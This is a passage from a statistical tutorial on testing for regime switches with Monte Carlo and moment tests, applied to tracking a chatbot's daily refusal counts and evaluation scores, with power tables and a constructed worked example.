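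By the same logic, the search can stop at the first candidate with a p-value above 0.05, because the test then cannot reject. Only a rejection requires the full search. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour give an example with one-regime data and 19 simulations. The statistic was 12.3, four simulated values were at least as large, and the search ended at its first candidate with p = 0.25.

### Restricting the search

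To save time, the analyst can search only near the estimated parameters. The guarantee then holds only in large samples, because the restricted set may not contain the true values. Dufour proves that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% plus the chance that the set misses the true parameters.

With a fixed distance around the estimate, such as 0.3, that chance shrinks to zero as the series gets longer. But how wide a range 0.3 gives depends on the units. The range is narrow for a refusal rate recorded as a percentage, but it covers almost every plausible value when the same rate is recorded as a fraction.

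Dufour and Luger instead searched two standard errors on either side of the estimate. In a long series, such an interval misses the true value of a single parameter about 5% of the time, so the proof guarantees only a false-alarm rate below about 10%. The actual rate is probably much lower, because taking the maximum p-value is already cautious. An analyst who wants a tighter bound can search a 99% set and reject only at p ≤ 0.04. The software of Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour can also search both ranges together.

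### Two regimes against three

Most of the large-sample tests compare one regime with two. The Monte Carlo tests allow any number of regimes under the null hypothesis, because the analyst only needs to simulate the null model.

To test two regimes against three, the analyst fits both models to the real series. The analyst then simulates many series under the two-regime null, drawing a sequence of regimes from the fitted p11 and p22 and then each day's measurement from the fitted distribution for that day's regime. The analyst fits both models to each simulated series and ranks the statistics as before. For normal measurements without carry-over, an MMC search covers six parameters (two means, two standard deviations and two staying probabilities) instead of two.

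The test of one regime against two should come first. If the series has only one regime, the two-regime null is still true, but the data can't determine p11 and p22. No estimate of them converges to a true value, so neither the LMC test nor a restricted search is justified, though the full MMC search remains valid.

Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour applied this sequence to US output growth, using 99 simulations. Each cell gives the LMC p-value and then the MMC p-value, for models in which only the mean switches.

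| Period | One regime against two | Two against three | Three against four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951–1984 | 0.35, 0.93 | – | – |
| 1951–2010 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.06, 0.23 | – |
| 1951–2024 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.52, 1.00 |

The first row is Hamilton's original series, for which the tests do not reject a single regime. When the years to 2010 are added, which include the 2008 financial crisis, the tests detect a second regime, though the MMC test only narrowly does so. Adding the years to 2024 produces a third. Treating the pandemic as a separate break in the mean had little effect on the estimated number of regimes in the closely related GDP series, so the pandemic may not explain the third regime. The number of regimes depends on the period covered, and an AI system's operator can expect it to grow as the series includes more unusual events.

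The alternative can also have several extra regimes, so the test can check whether two series switch together. Suppose an operator tracks a chatbot's refusals and its accuracy, and each has two regimes. Only two combinations of regimes occur if one change drives both series, but up to four can occur if they switch separately. A test of two regimes against four can therefore show whether the operator needs one explanation or two. For output growth in the United States and Canada, this test gave an MMC p-value of 0.67 for 1985 to 2019, so shared regimes were enough. The p-value fell to 0.05 when the data were extended to 2022.

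### Tests that use only residuals

Refitting a two-regime model thousands of times is slow. Dufour and Luger avoid this by using four statistics that need only the one-regime fit. If the regimes persist but eventually end, the measurements from a switching series, taken without regard to order, come from a mixture of two normal distributions. Each statistic measures one way in which a mixture can differ from a single normal distribution.

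Let e_t be day t's deviation from the average of the series, and let s² be the average of the squared deviations over the T days. The statistics are

M = |m2 − m1| / √(s1² + s2²)

V = v2 / v1

S = |Σ e_t³| / (T·s³)

K = |Σ e_t⁴ / (T·s⁴) − 3|

In M, m2 and s2² are the mean and variance of the positive deviations, and m1 and s1² are those of the negative ones. M is large when the data form two separate peaks. In V, v2 is the average of the squared deviations that exceed s², and v1 is the average of those below it. V is therefore large when some days are much more variable than others. S measures skewness, which appears when one regime is rarer than the other. K measures whether the tails are thicker or thinner than a normal distribution's.

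The table gives the values that these statistics approach as the series gets longer, for four constructed cases. In the second and third cases, the two regimes' means are two standard deviations apart. In the fourth, the means are equal but one regime's standard deviation is twice the other's.

| Constructed example | One regime | Two means, equal shares | Two means, 80% and 20% | Two variances, equal shares |
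|---|---|---|---|---|
| M (two peaks) | 1.87 | 2.06 | 1.85 | 1.64 |
| V (unequal variability) | 8.7 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| S (skewness) | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| K (tails) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 1.08 |

No single statistic detects every kind of switching, and some fall when they should rise. V falls when the means switch with equal shares, and M falls when the variance switches. A small gap between the means barely changes any of the statistics. If the average score switches between 70 and 72 in equal shares, with a noise variance of 9, K is only 0.02. The statistics also don't depend on the order of the days, so they can't detect the clustering that persistent regimes produce.

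These tests have the advantage of no nuisance parameters when there is no carry-over. Subtracting the average removes the unknown mean, and the unknown standard deviation cancels because every statistic is a ratio. The statistics do not involve the transition probabilities. The analyst can therefore simulate from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the ranking is exact.

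### Combining the four statistics

Running four separate tests at the 5% level would raise the overall false-alarm rate well above 5%. Testing each at 1.25% would keep the overall rate below 5%, but it tends to reduce power. Dufour and Luger instead combine the four results into one statistic and rank it.

The analyst first converts each of the four statistics into an approximate p-value, using a curve fitted to simulations. The *minimum rule* combines the p-values as 1 minus the smallest, and the *product rule* combines them as 1 minus their product. The minimum rule responds to one very unusual feature, while the product rule can also respond to several moderately unusual ones. The analyst applies the same rule to every simulated series and ranks the results.

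The four p-values are approximate and related in a complicated way, but this does not affect the final p-value, because the same calculation produced the simulated values.

Carry-over adds back one nuisance parameter for each earlier day in the model. With one earlier day, the parameter is φ, the coefficient on the previous day's measurement. The analyst picks a candidate φ and computes y_t − φ·y_(t−1) for each day. If the series has one regime and the candidate is right, this removes the carry-over and leaves independent normal values, which the analyst can then test. The analyst can run the test at the estimated φ only, which gives a local test, or search for the φ that gives the largest p-value.

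This search takes much less computation than the one for the likelihood ratio, where each candidate changes all the simulated statistics. Here a candidate changes only the observed statistic, because the simulated noise has no carry-over to remove. In a demonstration by Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour, using a series with 500 observations, two means and strong carry-over, 100 evaluations took about a thousandth of a second. M was 1.39, below its one-regime value, but V was 14.9 and K was 4.2. Both combined tests gave p = 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 simulations.

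Removing the carry-over can also hide regimes. With regime means of 5% and 10% and φ = 0.3, the adjusted series has four means: 3.5% and 7% on days when the regime continues, and 8.5% and 2% on the first day after a switch. With φ = 0.9, the means on days when the regime continues are 0.5% and 1%. If the regimes last for weeks, nearly all days are of this kind, and the two regimes look almost the same.

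The moment tests compare only one regime with two. They can't show whether a third is present.

### What identification-robust means

Econometricians call the MMC and moment tests *identification-robust* because their false-alarm rate stays under control even though p11, p22 and the second regime's parameters have no effect on one-regime data. The simulations use only the null model's parameters, so the tests don't need good estimates of the others.

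For the same reason, the staying probabilities can take any value up to 1. Unlike Qu and Zhuo's test, the Monte Carlo tests therefore suit a provider that replaces its model every few months.

A test that is robust in this sense may still be poor at finding regimes, and a rejection doesn't prove that they exist. The null model also has to have the right form. If refusals follow a weekly cycle that the null leaves out, no candidate in the search reproduces it, and the test may reject because of the cycle. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour acknowledge that every model is an approximation, and suggest interpreting the tests as a check on whether a given model is adequate compared with a richer one.

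The shape of the noise is part of that form. An analyst who knows the noise isn't normal can fix the problem by using the right distribution in both the likelihood and the simulations. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour also argue that simulating normal noise can still be valid in long series when the true noise is something else, though they warn that heavy tails can slow the convergence. This seems too optimistic when the variance can switch. Adding a second regime with a larger variance fits heavy-tailed noise better than a single normal distribution does, and the advantage grows with each day of data, so a longer series would make a false alarm more likely. The moment tests have the same weakness, since S and K respond to skewness or thick tails whatever their cause.

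Two further problems remain unsolved. One arises when a predictor, such as the mix of user requests, depends on past refusals. The analyst then has to simulate the predictor too, as with the bootstrap. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour propose assuming a simple joint model of the predictor and the refusals, but the result then also depends on that model.

The other problem arises when a switch depends on that day's shock, as it would if a provider restored an older version whenever refusals jumped. The standard model assumes that regimes change independently of the shocks. This assumption doesn't affect the false-alarm rate when the null is a single regime, because there are then no switches. But in a test of two regimes against three, the simulated series would switch independently of the shocks when the real series doesn't, so the threshold could be wrong.

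### The MSTest package

Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour provide these tests in MSTest, a package for the statistical language R. It runs the LMC and MMC likelihood-ratio tests. It also runs four procedures that compare only one regime with two: the local and maximised versions of the moment tests, the test of Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger, and Hansen's bound. *Hypothesis Testing for Markov Switching Models* (Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour, 2026) lists the same procedures for a development version from September 2026.

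For a likelihood-ratio test, the user supplies the series and specifies how many earlier days carry over, how many regimes each hypothesis has, and whether the mean, the variance or both can switch. According to R Documentation's *Monte Carlo Likelihood Ratio Test*, the software runs 99 simulations by default, and it discards the first 100 observations of each simulated series to limit the influence of the starting value. By default, the MMC test's search ends early only if the p-value reaches 1. Lowering this threshold to just above 0.05 saves much of the computing time when the test does not reject the null.

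The default settings for fitting also need care. The package's demonstration of the LMC test fits each two-regime model from a single starting point, while its estimation examples use 30. Using a single start for every fit keeps the size of the test correct, but the fit to the real series may miss the best two-regime solution and therefore the evidence for a second regime.

The main limitation of MSTest is that it simulates only normal noise, though later versions may add other distributions, such as the heavier-tailed Student-t. The package suits average scores whose noise is close to normal. It has no binomial model, so analysts with daily refusal counts have to write their own simulation and likelihood.

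## How often the tests are right, and how much data they need

The ranking argument shows that a Monte Carlo test's false alarm rate is limited, but not how often the test detects regimes that exist. To measure that, Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour simulated series with a known number of regimes and counted how often each test rejected the null hypothesis of a single regime.

Their simulated series have 100, 200 or 500 observations with normal noise, and the carry-over coefficient φ is either 0.1 or 0.9. In regime 1, the mean is 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. In regime 2, the mean rises to 2, the standard deviation doubles, or both. Regime 1 always has a 90% chance of continuing, and regime 2 has a 90% or a 50% chance. For each combination, they generated 1,000 series and ran every test at the 5% level, with 99 simulations for each Monte Carlo test. With 1,000 series, a test with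 a true size of 5% will usually reject between 3.6% and 6.4% of the time, so small differences between tests could be due to chance.

### False alarms

The table gives the lowest and highest rejection rates for one-regime series, across the three lengths and both values of φ. The last two rows are for two versions of the Carrasco, Hu and Ploberger test, one using the largest value (supTS) and the other using the weighted average (expTS).

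| Test | False alarms at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| LMC likelihood ratio | 4.7–5.3% |
| MMC likelihood ratio | 0.7–1.9% |
| Moment tests, local | 3.8–5.5% |
| Moment tests, maximised | 1.3–4.3% |
| supTS | 4.5–6.0% |
| expTS | 5.2–6.9% |

The LMC test's false-positive rate is not guaranteed in short series, but it was close to 5% even with 100 observations. The MMC test's rate was well below 5%. In separate simulations with φ = 0.5, Qu and Zhuo's SupLR test rejected about 7% of one-regime series with either 200 or 500 observations.

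The tests differ far more when φ = 1. The series is then a *random walk*: each value is the previous one plus noise, so the series has no level to return to. When there was only one regime, supTS rejected about 2% of random walks at 100 and 200 observations but 93% at 500. For expTS, the rates were 3%, 38% and 98%. The theory behind both tests assumes a series that keeps returning to a stable level. The LMC test's rate stayed between 4.5% and 5.7%, and the MMC test's never exceeded 4.5%. If an AI system's score wanders like this, an operator who collects more data and uses supTS will almost certainly report regimes that don't exist.

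### When the average switches

The next table shows how often four tests detected a shift in the mean when both regimes had a 90% chance of continuing. The moment test is the local version with the minimum rule.

| Power for a mean shift of 2 | φ = 0.1: 100 obs. | 200 | 500 | φ = 0.9: 100 obs. | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMC | 60% | 89% | 98% | 15% | 21% | 44% |
| MMC | 58% | 82% | 90% | 8% | 15% | 31% |
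| Moment test | 5% | 5% | 4% | 15% | 21% | 42% |
| supTS | 36% | 64% | 97% | 6% | 4% | 6% |

The LMC test needs about 200 observations to detect a two-standard-deviation shift nine times out of ten when there is little carry-over. If carry-over is strong, the test misses the same shift more than half the time, even with 500 observations.

This happens because carry-over can look like a regime. When φ = 0.9, the evidence for a second regime comes mostly from the days of a switch, when the mean jumps by 2. A one-regime model can treat that jump as a single large shock, which fades by only 10% a day and so keeps the series high for about as long as regime 2 would. Shorter spells are easier to tell from a fading shock because the series drops back suddenly. When regime 2 had only a 50% chance of continuing each day, LMC power at φ = 0.9 and 500 observations rose from 44% to 75%.

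Morley and Rabah (2014) warn in *Testing for a Markov-Switching Mean in Serially Correlated Data* that if a tester leaves carry-over out of the model to gain power, a rejection may show only that the one-regime model has the wrong persistence.

The moment test fails at φ = 0.1 for a related reason. In a one-regime model, clustering from persistent regimes counts as carry-over, which raises the estimate of φ to about 0.45 instead of 0.1 in long series with this design. Subtracting 45% of the previous day's value shrinks the gap between the regimes from 2 to 1.1 on most days, and the residuals look almost normally distributed. Qu and Zhuo trace the weakness of supTS to the same bias. In their simulations with 500 observations, φ = 0.5 and a constant that switched by two standard deviations, SupLR detected the regimes in every series and supTS in only 5%.

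However, the comparison with supTS depends on how the analyst sets up that test. For short spells of regime 2, with φ = 0.1 and 200 observations, Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour report 7% power for supTS and 51% for the LMC test. Dufour and Luger earlier found 47% power for supTS in simulations of the same case. Their version of supTS also tested for changes in the variance, which may explain the difference.

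### When the variance switches

Carry-over hardly affects the detection of a change in variance. When the noise doubled and each regime had a 90% chance of continuing, the LMC test detected the change in 52%, 84% and nearly 100% of series at φ = 0.1, and in 46%, 81% and nearly 100% at φ = 0.9. Subtracting the carry-over shrinks a gap in the mean but leaves the noise twice as large in one regime as in the other.

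The moment tests also work well when only the variance shifts. When spells of regime 2 were short, the local moment test with the minimum rule detected 48% of variance shifts at 100 observations, compared with 42% for the LMC test. An operator who suspects that a system's scores have become more erratic but kept the same average can therefore start with the moment test, which is quicker.

### Telling two regimes from three

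Counting regimes is much harder than showing that there is more than one. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour simulated series with persistent regimes and three means, −2, 0 and 2. At φ = 0.1, the LMC test rejected two regimes in favour of three in 40%, 84% and 95% of series of the three lengths. At φ = 0.9, it did so in only 7%, 7% and 9%, barely more than its false-alarm rate. With the same φ and 500 observations, however, a test of one regime against three rejected a single regime in more than 99% of such series. When carry-over is strong, a finding of "two regimes" is therefore best read as "at least two".

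Differences in variance also help less at this stage. When the regimes differed only in their standard deviations (0.5, 1 and 2), power was 9%, 24% and 58% at φ = 0.1. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour suggest that a very noisy regime can hide the differences between quieter ones. False alarms were not a serious problem, with rates of 4.2% to 6.6% for the LMC test and at most 4.1% for the MMC test.

### The record on US output

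Economists have tried most of these tests on US output growth, where nobody knows the true number of regimes. On Hamilton's original data, the other tests, like the LMC and MMC tests, do not reject a single regime. Dufour and Luger's local moment tests gave p-values of 0.57. In the paper that presents their software, Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour let only the mean switch and got p-values between 0.18 and 0.46 from supTS, expTS and Hansen's bound.

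The later recessions led the LMC and MMC tests to reject a single regime. But when only the mean could switch, supTS, expTS and Hansen's bound still failed to reject with data to 2010 and to 2024. When the variance could switch as well, every test rejected a single regime on both longer series.

The likelihood-ratio statistic also depends on how well the search finds the best fit. For the data to 2010, the statistic was 15.7 in the LMC run and 20.8 in the MMC run. It should have been the same in both, so at least one search must have stopped at a lower peak of the likelihood.

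Qu and Zhuo started with data from 1960 to early 1980 and added one quarter at a time. SupLR rejected the hypothesis of a single regime in 102 of the 140 resulting series, whereas supTS and the mixture test of Cho and White rejected it only once the data included the 2008 recession. Qu and Zhuo then simulated series of 188 and 220 quarters from their fitted two-regime models. SupLR detected the regimes in about 65% of these series. The mixture test detected them in 14% of the shorter series and 25% of the longer ones, and supTS in 24% and 10%.

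Hamilton's series covers 135 quarters but only seven recessions, so one severe recession can change the result. Adding the 2008 recession lowered Qu and Zhuo's estimate of average growth in recessions from −0.18% to −0.67% a quarter. The model then gave low recession probabilities to the mild downturns of 1969–70 and 2001.

The pandemic had an even larger effect. In Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour's three-regime model of US GDP up to 2024, where only the mean can switch, the regimes have average growth rates of −8.2%, 0.7% and 7.5% a quarter. Only the collapse in spring 2020 and the rebound that summer come close to the two extreme values, so two of the three "regimes" consist of a single quarter each. Controlling for the pandemic made so little difference because the control shifted the mean by one fixed amount throughout 2020 and 2021, which can't account for a fall followed by a rise. The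 test rejected two regimes at p = 0.01, but that doesn't show whether such quarters will recur.

### Counting visits as well as days

An operator who wants evidence of recurring regimes therefore needs a series long enough to include several visits to each regime, where a visit is an unbroken spell. The average number of visits to a regime is the length of the series divided by the sum of the two regimes' expected durations. This table applies that formula to the simulations with φ = 0.1 and a mean shift of 2.

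| Chance that regime 2 continues | Observations | Visits to regime 2 | Observations in regime 2 | LMC power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 5 | 50 | 60% |
| 90% | 200 | 10 | 100 | 89% |
| 90% | 500 | 25 | 250 | 98% |
| 50% | 100 | 8 | 17 | 25% |
| 50% | 200 | 17 | 33 | 51% |
| 50% | 500 | 42 | 83 | 93% |

In these cases, power depends more on the time spent in the rarer regime than on the total length of the series. A test on 500 observations with 83 in regime 2 has about the same power as a test on 200 observations with 100 in regime 2. For a gap of two standard deviations, a reasonable target is about 100 observations in the rarer regime, spread over ten visits. The invented chatbot, whose regimes last 20 and 10 days on average, would reach that target in 300 days. After 60 days it would have entered regime 2 only twice.

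Rare regimes take much longer. If a fault lasts ten days on average and the normal regime between faults lasts 200, a 100-day series has a 58% chance of containing no fault, in which case no test can find it. Even a full year has a 15% chance of containing none. Ten visits to the fault regime would take almost six years.

Measuring every hour doesn't solve this problem. A month of hourly rounds gives 720 observations but may contain only one switch if the regimes last for weeks. Hourly data also tend to have stronger carry-over. A disturbance with a correlation of 0.9 from one hour to the next has a correlation of only 0.08 after a day, so the same disturbance could put an hourly series in the φ = 0.9 columns of the power table and a daily series close to the φ = 0.1 columns. Random variation in the replies weakens this effect because that variation is new in every round. For regimes that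 last weeks, combining the hourly rounds into daily averages is simpler. Hourly testing is worthwhile when the regimes last for hours. If each regime lasts ten hours on average, 200 hourly rounds, or just over eight days, contain about ten visits to each.

### Widening the gap with more prompts

The power figures depend on the gap between the regimes in standard deviations, which an operator can increase by sending more prompts per round. If the regimes have refusal rates θ1 and θ2 and each round has n fresh prompts, the gap is approximately

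|θ2 − θ1| / √(v/n + τ²)

where v is the average of θ1(1 − θ1) and θ2(1 − θ2), and τ is again the standard deviation of the shared disturbance. A fixed battery usually has less noise, so its gap would be wider.

| Prompts per round | 5% and 10%, no shared disturbance | 5% and 10%, τ = 1 point | 5% and 6%, no shared disturbance | 5% and 6%, τ = 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
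| 200 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 800 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2,000 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

With 200 prompts a day, a change from 5% to 10% is wider than the gap in the simulations, but a change from 5% to 6% is far narrower. In Qu and Zhuo's results for 500 observations and regimes that lasted ten observations on average, SupLR power rose from 9% for a gap of 0.4 standard deviations to 59% for 1.2 and 100% for 2. These are gaps in the switching constant. With φ = 0.5, half of each value carries over to the next, so the regimes' averages eventually differ by twice as much. A series without carry-over would probably need a wider gap for the same power.

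The operator would need about 2,000 prompts a day and almost no shared disturbance to detect the one-point change reliably. With a shared disturbance of one point, the gap cannot exceed one standard deviation however many prompts the operator runs, so finding the cause of the disturbance helps more than adding prompts.

Adding a second metric is not a reliable substitute for more prompts. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour also tested pairs of series that switched together and whose noise had a correlation of 0.75. When carry-over was low and regimes were persistent, the LMC test detected a mean shift 25% of the time with 100 observations and 64% with 200, compared with 60% and 89% for a single series. Because the noise was so strongly correlated, the second series widened the gap between the regime means only from 2 to about 2.1 standard deviations, while the model had many more parameters to estimate.

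## Running the test on refusal counts

All of those power figures come from series with normal noise. A daily refusal count is a whole number between zero and the size of the battery, and its distribution is skewed when refusal rates are low. That skew can cause a test built for normal noise to detect a second regime that doesn't exist.

### How a normal test misfires

Suppose a chatbot always refuses 5% of prompts and the operator sends it 200 new prompts a day. The count averages 10, so it can fall at most 10 below the average, but it can rise much further above it. The skewness of a binomial count is

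(1 − 2θ) / √(nθ(1 − θ))

which here is 0.9/3.08, or 0.29. A normal distribution has zero skewness. In a sample of T normal measurements, the measured skewness varies around zero with a standard deviation of about √(6/T), which is 0.17 for 200 days and 0.11 for 500. A test at the 5% level therefore rejects when the skewness exceeds about 0.34 with 200 days, or 0.21 with 500. The chatbot's true skewness lies between these two thresholds. A test based on skewness alone would report a second regime in about 40% of 200-day series and 75% of 500-day series, and collecting still more data would bring the false-alarm rate close to 100%.

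Dufour and Luger's moment tests have this problem directly, because skewness is one of their four statistics. The likelihood ratio has it too, because a common low regime and a rarer high one together fit a lopsided distribution better than a single normal curve. The skewness adds roughly T × 0.29²/6 to the statistic, or about 3 with 200 days and 7 with 500. Neither more simulations nor the MMC search helps, because the simulated noise is normal, and a normal distribution has no skewness whatever its mean and variance.

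A larger battery of prompts reduces the problem, and with 2,000 prompts a day the skewness is only 0.09. Rarer behaviour makes the problem worse. At a refusal rate of 1% and 200 prompts, the skewness is 0.70.

Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, show that fitting the wrong distribution can badly distort the estimated number of regimes. They simulated 100 series of 5,000 observations from two regimes, one of which had a heavier tail than the fitted model allowed. BIC selected three regimes in every series, but always selected two when the fitted distributions had the right form. The extra regime appears because a regime whose distribution is a mixture of two simpler ones is mathematically the same as two regimes that the system picks between at random each day.

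### Choosing the null

The remedy is to simulate one-regime series with the same type of noise as the battery produces, which depends on how the operator collects the replies.

| How the data arise | Null to simulate | What a binomial null does instead |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts every day, one reply each | Binomial | – |
| New questions every day, several replies or wordings each | Beta-binomial for each question | Reports false regimes |
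| The same unlike prompts every day | A separate refusal rate for each prompt | Misses real regimes |
| Disturbances that affect a whole day's replies | Beta-binomial for each day | Reports false regimes |

A *beta-binomial* count is a binomial count whose refusal rate is itself drawn from a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1. If the daily rate has mean θ and standard deviation τ, the beta distribution's two parameters are θ(1/ρ − 1) and (1 − θ)(1/ρ − 1), where ρ = τ²/[θ(1 − θ)]. For a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the parameters are about 24 and 450.

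That wobble raises the variance of a 200-prompt count from 9.5 to 13.5. After 200 days, the measured variance would typically be four standard errors above the value expected under a binomial null, so a test against that null would almost certainly detect a regime that doesn't exist.

Results from programming tests can vary much less or much more than a binomial model predicts. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Treating all the runs as one binomial sample gave a typical model an error margin twice as wide as it should be for those 99 problems. For performance on new problems, the same margin was only half as wide as it should be, because five runs of one problem give little more information than one. At their median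 estimate of the correlation between runs, an operator who asked 40 new questions five times each would get about four times the binomial variance.

With a fixed battery, a binomial null can hide a switch because it overstates the noise in the counts. Suppose the average of the earlier battery of unlike prompts, whose count has a standard deviation of 1.6, alternates between 10 and 13 refusals. The gap is almost two standard deviations, but the counts' overall standard deviation is only 2.2, while a binomial null predicts 3.3. Under that null, the spread of the counts is therefore evidence against a second regime, and only their order can support one.

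Correlated replies can distort a hidden-class model even when the model has no time component. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses repeated judgments of each answer to estimate how often language models misjudge answers, without knowing which are correct. On one dataset, the binomial model's intervals were about twelve times narrower than the beta-binomial model's. The binomial model also underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings, while the beta-binomial model underestimated it in 26. The binomial model attributed the agreement between repeated judgments to the hidden classes, much as a binomial regime model attributes a bad day to a second regime.

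The daily series alone isn't enough to tell which null is right. As *Parameter-driven models for time series of count data* (2017) notes, a hidden Markov model for counts produces both extra spread and correlation over time, so extra spread could come from regimes or from daily disturbances. Back-to-back runs of the battery and a frozen reference model help separate the two. The difference between two back-to-back counts should have a variance of 19 for 200 fresh prompts at a 5% refusal rate, but 5 for the battery of unlike prompts. Zhou and colleagues warn that provider caching would break the assumption that repeated runs are independent, so the second run shouldn't return stored replies.

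The analyst can also check the fitted distribution. Nasri, Rémillard and Thioub (*Are Information criteria good enough to choose the right the number of regimes?*, 2023) convert each count into a number between 0 and 1. They take the model's probability of a smaller count and add a random fraction of its probability of the observed count. Under a constant 5% rate, 10 refusals become a random number between 0.455 and 0.583. If the model is right, these numbers are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. A parametric bootstrap tests whether any unevenness is larger than chance would produce.

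For a regime test, this check is most useful on the two-regime model. If even that model fits poorly, the noise distribution is a likely cause, and rejecting the one-regime model is little evidence of switching. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the check has little power when counts are small. For Poisson counts, Nasri and colleagues found that the regimes' averages must be quite different for the check to detect a missing regime, especially in short series.

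If no standard distribution fits, *Penalized estimation of flexible hidden Markov models for time series of counts* shows how to estimate the probability of each count from the data, with a penalty that keeps the probabilities of neighbouring counts similar.

### The procedure

With a null chosen, the test follows the Monte Carlo recipe:

1. Fix the null, the number of simulations, the number of starting points for each fit and the random seed before looking at the series.
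2. Fit one regime and two regimes to the real counts, with the same kind of noise in both models, and compute the likelihood-ratio statistic.
3. Simulate 99 series from the fitted one-regime model. Give each the same number of days as the real series, and the same number of valid replies on each day.
4. Refit both models to every simulated series in the same way, break ties at random and compute the LMC p-value.
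5. If it is at most 0.05, search the other parameter values of the one-regime model for the MMC p-value.

The last step is easy for the binomial null, whose only unknown is the refusal rate. The analyst stores a random number between 0 and 1 for every simulated reply, counts the reply as a refusal if the number is below the candidate rate, and searches over a fine grid of rates. The beta-binomial null has two unknowns, θ and τ. The null for a fixed battery has one unknown per prompt, and with 200 prompts that is too many to search thoroughly.

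Shuffling avoids that search. Dufour proves that the ranking argument requires only that the statistics be *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, and this covers tests that rearrange the data at random. For a fixed battery, the analyst separately shuffles each prompt's replies across the days. A prompt that drew 7 refusals in 60 days still has 7 in every shuffled series, but on random days. If there is only one regime and the replies are independent, all these arrangements are equally likely whatever the prompts' refusal rates, so the p-value is exact and the analyst doesn't have to estimate the rates.

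If disturbances affect whole days, the analyst can shuffle the days instead and keep each day's replies together. This works for any noise distribution, as long as the disturbances don't persist from one day to the next. It uses only the order of the days, so it ignores the evidence in how widely the daily counts vary. Neither kind of shuffling can test two regimes against three, because under a two-regime null the order of the days isn't random.

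The likelihood used to compute the statistic doesn't have to match the noise exactly. With a fixed battery of prompts, the analyst can fit normal models, whose variance adjusts to the battery's low noise, and rank the resulting statistic among those from shuffled copies of the series. The false-alarm rate depends on the shuffling, so a poor likelihood only reduces the test's power.

### A decision with 19 simulations

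In this constructed example, an operator has 60 daily counts from fresh prompts, with an average refusal rate of 6%. The likelihood-ratio statistic is 8.7. The operator simulates 19 one-regime series at a 6% rate and gets these statistics, in order of size:

0, 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.8, 2.1, 2.4, 2.9, 3.3, 3.8, 4.3, 4.9, 5.6, 6.2, 7.0, 7.9

None of the 19 simulated statistics is as large as the observed 8.7, so the LMC p-value is (0 + 1)/(19 + 1) = 0.05, and the test rejects a single regime. Breaking the tie between the two zeros doesn't affect the p-value, because neither equals the observed value. Six of the 19 exceed 3.84, the ordinary chi-squared threshold for one extra parameter, even though every simulated series has only one regime.

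The operator then runs the MMC search. At a candidate rate of 5%, the same random numbers produce slightly different counts, and the largest simulated statistic rises from 7.9 to 9.1. One simulated value now exceeds the observed 8.7, so the p-value is (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10, and the MMC test doesn't reject.

The operator should report that the LMC test narrowly found a second regime and the MMC test did not confirm it. With 19 simulations, one series was enough to reverse the result, so they should repeat both tests with 99 simulations.

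### Evaluation scores

The same procedure applies to many evaluation scores, because they are counts in another form. A score of 83% on 100 pass-or-fail questions is 83 passes. Graded answers, such as essays that a judge scores from 0 to 1, are not counts, but the analyst can still shuffle each item's scores across the days. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues use a similar permutation test in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) to compare two versions of a model on graded answers. They found it more effective than first converting each grade to a pass or a fail, which discards information.

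Scores vary less when their average is close to 100%. On 100 fresh pass-or-fail questions, the standard deviation is 3.0 points when the average is 90% and 1.7 points when it is 97%. A regime with a higher average therefore also has steadier scores. A binomial model includes this link automatically, while a normal model needs a separate variance for each regime.

Analysts often transform scores to use software that assumes normal noise. The *arcsine transformation* replaces a proportion x with arcsin(√x), which for binomial noise has a variance of about 1/(4n) at almost any rate. The *logit*, log(x/(1 − x)), stretches the ends of the scale, removing its upper and lower limits. Neither makes small counts normal. For the chatbot that refuses 5% of 200 prompts, the arcsine changes the skewness from 0.29 to about −0.15, while the logit changes it to about −0.6, making it about twice as skewed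 as the raw count.

The arcsine transformation is enough when half the raw skewness is small compared with √(6/T). It isn't enough with 200 prompts a day over 500 days, where a skewness test on the transformed data would still give a false alarm in about a quarter of series. With 2,000 prompts a day, the rate falls to about 7%. If the score stays between roughly 30% and 70%, neither transformation changes it much, and the raw score is usually close enough to normal. The arcsine's constant variance assumes binomial noise, so it doesn't hold for a fixed set of dissimilar prompts.

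The logit is more useful inside the model, when scores rise as the provider releases new versions. Rodriguez-Rondon and Dufour allow a trend in both the null and the alternative. For counts, the analyst can write the logit of the pass rate as a + b·t, add a regime effect in the alternative only, and simulate from the fitted trend. Without the trend in the null, steady improvement can look like a low regime followed by a high one. If the release dates are known, a separate level for each version is better than a straight line, because the analyst is then testing for switches within a version. An analyst who shuffles the data should also shuffle only within versions.

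### Many metrics at once

An operator who tests 40 stable metrics at the 5% level gets two false alarms on average. If the metrics are independent, the chance of at least one is 87%.

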